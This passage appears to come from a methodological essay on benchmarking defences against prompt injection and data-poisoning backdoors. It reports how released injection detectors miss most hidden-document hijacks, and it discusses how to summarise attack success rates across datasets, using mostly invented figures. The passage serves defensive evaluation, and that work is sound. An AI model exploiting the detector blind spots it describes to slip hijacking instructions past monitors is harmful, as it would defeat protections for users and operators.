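The best type of detector can also change between datasets. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, set each detector's threshold on validation data and left it unchanged for three outside test sets. Fine-tuned language models did best on a set that combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. On a set that paired injections with NotInject's harmless lookalikes, a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies was competitive.

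### Are detectors less confident about unfamiliar attacks?

If a detector gave unfamiliar attacks middling scores, an application could handle them more safely by sending those texts to a person or a slower check. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this with three released detectors and a language model acting as a judge. Biswas set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on the harmless prompts in deepset and then left it unchanged. The hijacks in the table are instructions hidden in a document that change how the model answers, for example by making it reply in code or another language.

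| Detector | Missed in deepset (%) | Missed jailbreaks (%) | Missed hijacks (%) | False alarms on harmless documents (%) | AUC for hijacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8 | 13.6 | 69.3 | 39.7 | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53.2 | 1.0 | 69.3 | 14.5 | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 83.7 | 8.3 | 96.7 | 2.7 | 0.585 |
| Language-model judge | 31.2 | 8.1 | 80.5 | 0.1 | 0.909 |

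The judge and ProtectAI v2 both miss most hijacks, but for different reasons. The judge ranks hijacks above harmless documents fairly reliably, and its false alarm rate is 0.1%, so its threshold could be lowered. ProtectAI v2 ranks them slightly worse than chance, so no threshold would make it useful against them.

Biswas measured a detector's confidence in its misses as one minus the score, averaged over the attacks it missed. This was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every kind of attack with enough misses to measure. For the three released detectors, these high values follow almost entirely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack is one that scores below the threshold, so the detector's confidence in any miss had to be above 0.97. Because deepset has only 399 harmless prompts, the four highest-scoring ones effectively set each threshold.

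Biswas's results on calibration are more informative. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of texts scoring 0.2 are attacks. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) had a calibration error of 0.062 on a set of 60 scams and false claims hidden among 778 harmless documents. A detector that scored every text zero would have an error of just 0.072, because attacks are rare in this set. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907, which means that it gave them an average score of about 0.09.

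The detector still caught 78% of these attacks, because its threshold was 0.004 and most harmless documents scored lower. Its scores were useful for ranking these texts but badly wrong as probabilities. An application that treated a score of 0.09 as a 9% chance of attack would let most of these attacks through.

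## What is lost in a single number, and what should be reported with it?

The mean absolute difference score does not show how many attacks a defence lets through or on which datasets it fails. Dropping one dataset can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Other summary measures have weaknesses too, so researchers should publish the results for each dataset and use any summary as a guide to them.

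### Equal scores and reversed rankings

The table gives invented attack success rates, in per cent, for three defences with the same score.

| Invented defence | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 13.3 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 13.3 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 100 | 80 | 13.3 |

Defence C is nearly useless, while A stops every attack on two datasets. Adding the mean would separate the three defences, but somebody whose data resemble dataset 3 should still choose B, even though A has the lower mean.

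The choice of datasets matters as much as the formula. Suppose that on three datasets, defence D has rates of 10, 10 and 40, and defence E has rates of 5, 30 and 30. The next table shows their scores on all three datasets and with each one left out in turn.

| Datasets used | Score of D | Score of E | More consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 13.3 | 11.1 | E |
| Without dataset 1 | 15.0 | 0 | E |
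| Without dataset 2 | 15.0 | 12.5 | E |
| Without dataset 3 | 0 | 12.5 | D |

The situation in the last row could easily occur in practice. If dataset 3 were as large as ImageNet-1K, a researcher with little computing time might leave it out and report that D is perfectly consistent.

### Other ways to summarise the results

The table compares some common summaries on A, B, C and two more sets of invented rates. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

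| Attack success rates (%) | Worst dataset | Interquartile range | Coefficient of variation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 30 | 30 | 15 | 1.73 | 13.3 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 30 | 15 | 0.87 | 13.3 |
| 70, 70, 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.22 | 13.3 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| 60, 70, 80 | 80 | 10 | 0.14 | 6.7 |

The **worst-dataset rate** is the highest attack success rate on any dataset, $M = \max_i a_i$. It suits a cautious user who does not know which tested dataset is most like their own. But it ignores the other datasets, so rates of 0, 0 and 30 give the same value as 30, 30 and 30. Adding a dataset can raise it but never lower it, which discourages thorough testing. Chance also pushes it up. If a defence has the same true rate on three datasets and the standard deviation between runs is 15 points, the highest of three single-run results will be about 13 points above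 the true rate on average.

**Mean and worst dataset together.** With three datasets, these two numbers almost determine the score. If $\mu$ is the mean, then

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(M-\mu) \le \text{score} \le \tfrac{4}{3}(M-\mu)$$

The score is at the lower limit when the worst dataset is the one farthest from the mean, as for defence A, and at the upper limit when two datasets tie for worst, as for B. A reader can therefore work out the score to within a factor of two from the mean and the worst rate, but cannot work out either of those from the score alone.

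The weakness of this pair is the mean. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, doubts that averages are meaningful when results on different datasets are not on a comparable scale. Averages also let one excellent result compensate for several poor ones, or one total failure outweigh fair results elsewhere. He makes an exception for closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from several institutions, but handwritten digits and photographs are not related in that way. The objection applies equally to the mean absolute difference score, which is calculated from distances to the same mean.

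**Interquartile range.** This is the distance between the first and third quartiles, $Q_3 - Q_1$, which is the spread of the middle half of the results. It is useful with dozens of datasets, when a few odd results would distort other measures. In security, however, those odd results may be the ones that matter. If a defence stops every attack on 16 datasets and none on another four, its interquartile range is zero. With three datasets, the interquartile range adds no information beyond the range. Its value also depends on which of several quartile rules the statistical software uses. For rates of 10, 20 and 60, one common rule gives 25, half the range, while another gives 50, the whole range.

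The **coefficient of variation**, $s/\mu$, divides the standard deviation $s$ by the mean $\mu$ so that quantities of different sizes can be compared. This suits running times, since one minute of variation matters more in a two-minute job than in a ten-hour one. For attack success rates, it makes good defences look inconsistent. A defence with rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6% gets 0.88, and one with rates of 60%, 70% and 80% gets 0.14, so the nearly perfect defence appears six times less consistent.

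The ranking also depends on whether the researcher counts attacks that succeed or attacks that fail. When the coefficient of variation is calculated from the share that fail, it is 0.003 for the first defence and 0.33 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The mean absolute difference score is the same either way. Abad and colleagues recommend the coefficient of variation for repeated runs of one experiment, but it has the same problem there whenever attack success is low, and it is undefined if every attack fails.

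**Average ranks.** A researcher can avoid assuming a common scale by ranking the defences on each dataset, with 1 for the lowest attack success, and averaging each defence's ranks. The Friedman test then checks whether the averages differ more than chance would explain. For $k$ defences on $N$ datasets, with average ranks $R_1$ to $R_k$, its statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

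The Friedman statistic is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they move apart. Demšar recommends the Friedman test for comparing several methods, followed by another test to find which of them differ. In his example, four versions of a decision-tree algorithm had average ranks of 1.964, 2.000, 2.893 and 3.143 over 14 datasets. A corrected form of the Friedman test detected a difference somewhere among them. The follow-up test for comparing every pair required a gap of 1.25 between average ranks, but the largest gap was 1.18, so it could not identify which versions differed.

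Three datasets are far too few for this method. Demšar's rule of thumb is that the usual approximation needs more than ten datasets and more than five methods. If ten defences were tested on three datasets, then by his follow-up formula two of them would need average ranks about 7.8 apart, out of a possible 9, to count as significantly different.

Ranks also measure relative success, not consistency. A defence that lets through 80% of attacks on every dataset will always rank first if its competitors let through 90%. Its average rank also depends on which competitors are included. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) compares two methods on 20 datasets. One has an accuracy of 50% on the first ten and 80% on the rest, and the other has the reverse, so they are equal overall. When three more methods are added, their average ranks become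 2 and 3.5, and the difference between them is significant in the follow-up test.

This could favour researchers who test several weaker variants of their own new method. Where an older method loses to the new one, it may also lose to the variants, which lowers its rank further. Where the older method wins, the variants rank below both methods and change neither one's rank. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts the datasets each one wins. But a sign test on three datasets can't be convincing, because when two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three a quarter of the time.

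**Performance profiles.** Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed a curve instead of a number. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still counts such curves among the most widely adopted tools in optimisation. For defences, the curve would start from the ratio

$$r_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}}{\min_k a_{i,k}}$$

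which compares defence $j$'s attack success on dataset $i$ with the best defence's. The profile is the share of datasets on which this ratio is at most $\tau$, plotted against $\tau$. It shows how often a defence was best ($\tau = 1$) and how often it came within, say, twice the best rate ($\tau = 2$). The usual convention is that a failed run never counts as close to the best, so the curve of a defence that crashes on one dataset in three cannot rise above two thirds. This deals with missing runs better than the mean absolute difference score, which has no rule for them.

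The ratio suits running times better than attack success rates. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) specifies that the measure must be greater than zero, so if even one defence stops every attack on a dataset, the ratios for that dataset are undefined. The difference between success rates of 0.1% and 1% also counts as much as the difference between 5% and 50%, because both are tenfold.

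A defence's profile also depends on which other defences it is compared with. Suppose one defence has rates of 10, 10 and 50 on three datasets, and another has 30, 30 and 20. The first is within twice the best rate on two datasets, and the second on one. If a third defence with rates of 4, 4 and 60 is added, the first is no longer within twice the best rate on any dataset, while the second still is on one.

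A simpler curve avoids these problems by showing, for each possible rate $x$, the share of datasets on which attack success is $x$ or lower. With only three datasets, though, a list of the rates is easier to read than a curve.

**Prediction interval.** None of the summaries so far estimates how a defence would do on a new dataset. A random-effects model can, because it treats the tested datasets as random draws from a larger population. If the rates follow a normal distribution and each dataset contributes one rate, a 95% prediction interval is

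$$\mu \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is 4.30 for three datasets and 2.26 for ten. Rates of 12, 15 and 18 give an interval from about 0% to 30%, even though the score is only 2. Ten datasets with the same mean and standard deviation would give 8% to 22%. For rates of 10, 20 and 60, the interval runs from −101% to 161%, which includes every possible rate.

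The prediction interval is the only summary here that estimates how the defence would perform on a new dataset, which many readers want to know. With three datasets, the interval is usually too wide to be useful. Its weakness is that it assumes the datasets were sampled at random. The simple formula also counts noise between runs as variation between datasets. Modelling the log-odds of success would keep the interval between 0% and 100%.

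### Research on combining benchmark results

Researchers who rank language models or image classifiers over many tasks face a similar problem. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, criticised ranking systems by their mean score and proposed voting rules instead. The choice of tasks can still greatly affect the ranking, whichever rule a researcher uses.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models using different selections of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three. On another benchmark, Long Range Arena, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they examined separately.

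Dehghani and colleagues also object that averaging over tasks favours all-round models, when a user may want one that does a single task very well. The objection is stronger for a consistency score, which does not measure how good the best result is.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks combine numerical scores, as the mean absolute difference score does, and others combine only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

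Their example has three models and nine tasks. Counting every pair of models on every task, models 1 and 2 both win ten comparisons, so they tie. Then a fourth model joins, and no task changes its order of the first three. Model 2 beats the newcomer on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for model 1, but the rankings they list give 16.)

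The mean absolute difference score avoids this problem because it uses only a defence's own results. But Zhang and Hardt show that benchmarks based on numerical scores have a different weakness. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order. They then searched for the amounts of noise that would most change the overall ranking. This reversed the order of 54% of model pairs on OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, and 11% on GLUE, whose tasks are more alike.

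Across the benchmarks studied, the correlation between disagreement among tasks and instability of the ranking was 0.96. The instability was measured in worst cases, where a task could keep as little as about 1% of its correct labels, so ordinary changes should affect the ranking less.

A weaker attack can have a similar effect on the mean absolute difference score. Defences D and E have attack success rates of 10, 10, 40 and 5, 30, 30 on datasets 1 to 3. If the attack becomes half as successful on dataset 3, the rates become 10, 10, 20 and 5, 30, 15. E is still the better defence on dataset 3, and the rates on the other two datasets are unchanged. But E had the lower score before, and now D does, with 4.4 against 8.9.

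Abad and colleagues advise testing defences on datasets of varied complexity. But the more the results differ between datasets, the more an overall ranking depends on details such as the strength of the attack on each one. Using varied datasets is therefore a good reason to publish the results for each one.

Later studies suggest that the problem occurs in practice, but not in every case. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) combined measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length for the same models on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam benchmark. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model to the comparison reversed the order of two others.

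Majority voting between the measures can also produce a cycle instead of a ranking. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The same could happen to three defences compared on attack success, clean accuracy and running time.

Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions that rule out such circles. One is that the models can be put in an order where, on every measure, one model scores best and scores get steadily worse on either side of it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or about 41%. Researchers can test for this condition before combining measures.

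Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, studied models that turn texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning. They varied the datasets and combined the results using 15 different methods. Some models stayed near the top for a particular task whichever datasets and method were used, but only a few did so across tasks.

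They also grouped datasets on which the models' results were strongly correlated. Three of the four datasets for grouping French texts by topic fell into one group, so the four amounted to little more than two separate tests. Several small image datasets might likewise provide less evidence about a defence than the same number of independent datasets would.

The choice of formula may matter less than the choice of datasets. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026), a study of Slavic languages, found that different ways of combining results gave almost identical rankings, with an average agreement of 0.986, where 1 is perfect. But most tasks had too few datasets to test whether a different selection would have changed the ranking. Comparisons of defences on three datasets have the same problem. The standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation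 will nearly always rank the defences in the same order, but this is not evidence that the order would stay the same with a fourth dataset.

Some disagreement between benchmarks may come from unequal preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems were much more alike when the researchers adapted each model to the task before testing it. Defences might also rank more consistently if they were tuned equally instead of being tested at their default settings.

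### When is a single score useful?

A single score is practical because five attacks, four models, four poisoning rates and three datasets produce up to 240 attack success rates for one defence, or up to 3,120 for the 13 defences in Abad and colleagues' charts. The mean absolute difference score is easy to calculate, is in percentage points and does not change when another defence is added to the comparison.

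However, the score failed as a way to choose defences in its first use, because none of the three defences with the lowest scores was usable on ImageNet-1K.

Minimum standards work better as a filter. A lenient filter might accept any defence with attack success of at most 50% and clean accuracy of at least 20% on every dataset. At a poisoning rate of 5%, none of the eight defences in the earlier comparison of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K would pass. That is the right result, because none performed acceptably on both datasets.

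The score adds little when comparing only defences that pass a strict filter. If a defence lets through at most 10% of attacks on each of three datasets, its score cannot exceed 4.4, and chance alone could produce differences of that size between defences.

The score is more useful for deciding which results to examine first. A high score means that something changed between datasets. The cause may be a failed defence, a weak attack or, as with Metasift, an unusually good result on one dataset. A low score is not a reason to skip the separate rates.

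A user may not need a defence that works consistently across datasets. A company that classifies only photographs, for example, has no reason to reject a defence for failing on handwritten digits. Abad and colleagues write that defences tailored to one application are often more reliable in industry, and they recommend combining general methods with specialised ones.

Choosing datasets carefully could reduce the number of results. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats this as finding a small set of datasets that preserves the ranking from a larger one. But this requires results on the larger set first, and a small set that preserves the overall ranking may still leave out the one dataset on which a particular defence fails.

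### A minimal report for one defence

A small table can hold the results of one experiment. This one shows results for an invented defence tested against one attack, with one model, one poisoning rate and five runs on each dataset. Rates in the table are percentages, and standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Standard deviation between runs | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with defence | Runs finished |
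| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 2 | 99 | 98 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 96 | 12 | 9 | 78 | 74 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 35 | 20 | 70 | 61 | 3 of 5 |

Below the table, the researcher would add the mean attack success rate (17%), the worst attack success rate (35%, on dataset 3), and the mean absolute difference score (12.0).

The score needs a qualification because some runs failed, as the last column shows. If the defence does not finish, the user may have to use the undefended model, so one reasonable rule is to count each failed run at the undefended attack success rate of 80%. This raises attack success on dataset 3 to 53% and the score to 20.0. The researcher should report both scores and state the rule used for the second.

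Each of the other columns also prevents a particular mistake. The undefended rate shows that the defence did worst on dataset 3, where the attack was weakest to begin with. Clean accuracy would reveal a collapsed model. The standard deviation shows how far a user's single run might be from the average, and on dataset 3 it is large enough that one run could easily let through half the attacks.

A study with many experiments would need one such table for each, which is too much to print but easy to publish as a data file. The paper itself could show one table per attack and name the experiment with the worst result. Readers could then recalculate the score, leave out a dataset or try another summary. Akinrele and Gowda do something similar for prompt-injection detectors. They show which type of detector does best in each test setting, without declaring an overall winner.

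Abad and colleagues recommend about half of this minimal report. They ask researchers to give attack success and clean accuracy, repeat runs, and report averages with standard deviations. Their guidelines omit undefended attack success, although they criticise many papers for leaving it out and publish their own figures for it. The guidelines also omit failed runs, the worst dataset and, more surprisingly, the mean absolute difference score.

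They ask for more in other respects, including a measurement of clean accuracy when the defence runs on a model with no backdoor. This would take one more column and would show whether the defence itself causes damage. They also want researchers to report the running time, compared with the time without the defence on the same hardware, which only about 5% of the papers they surveyed do. Running time belongs in the minimal report, together with any time limit, because a run that fails after ten hours might succeed for a user who can wait for twenty.

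Abad and colleagues also want every evaluation to include an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get round it. One was considered for about 58% of the surveyed defences. Including one takes further experiments, not just fuller reporting, but without them the worst rate in the table applies only to attackers who do not adjust to the defence.
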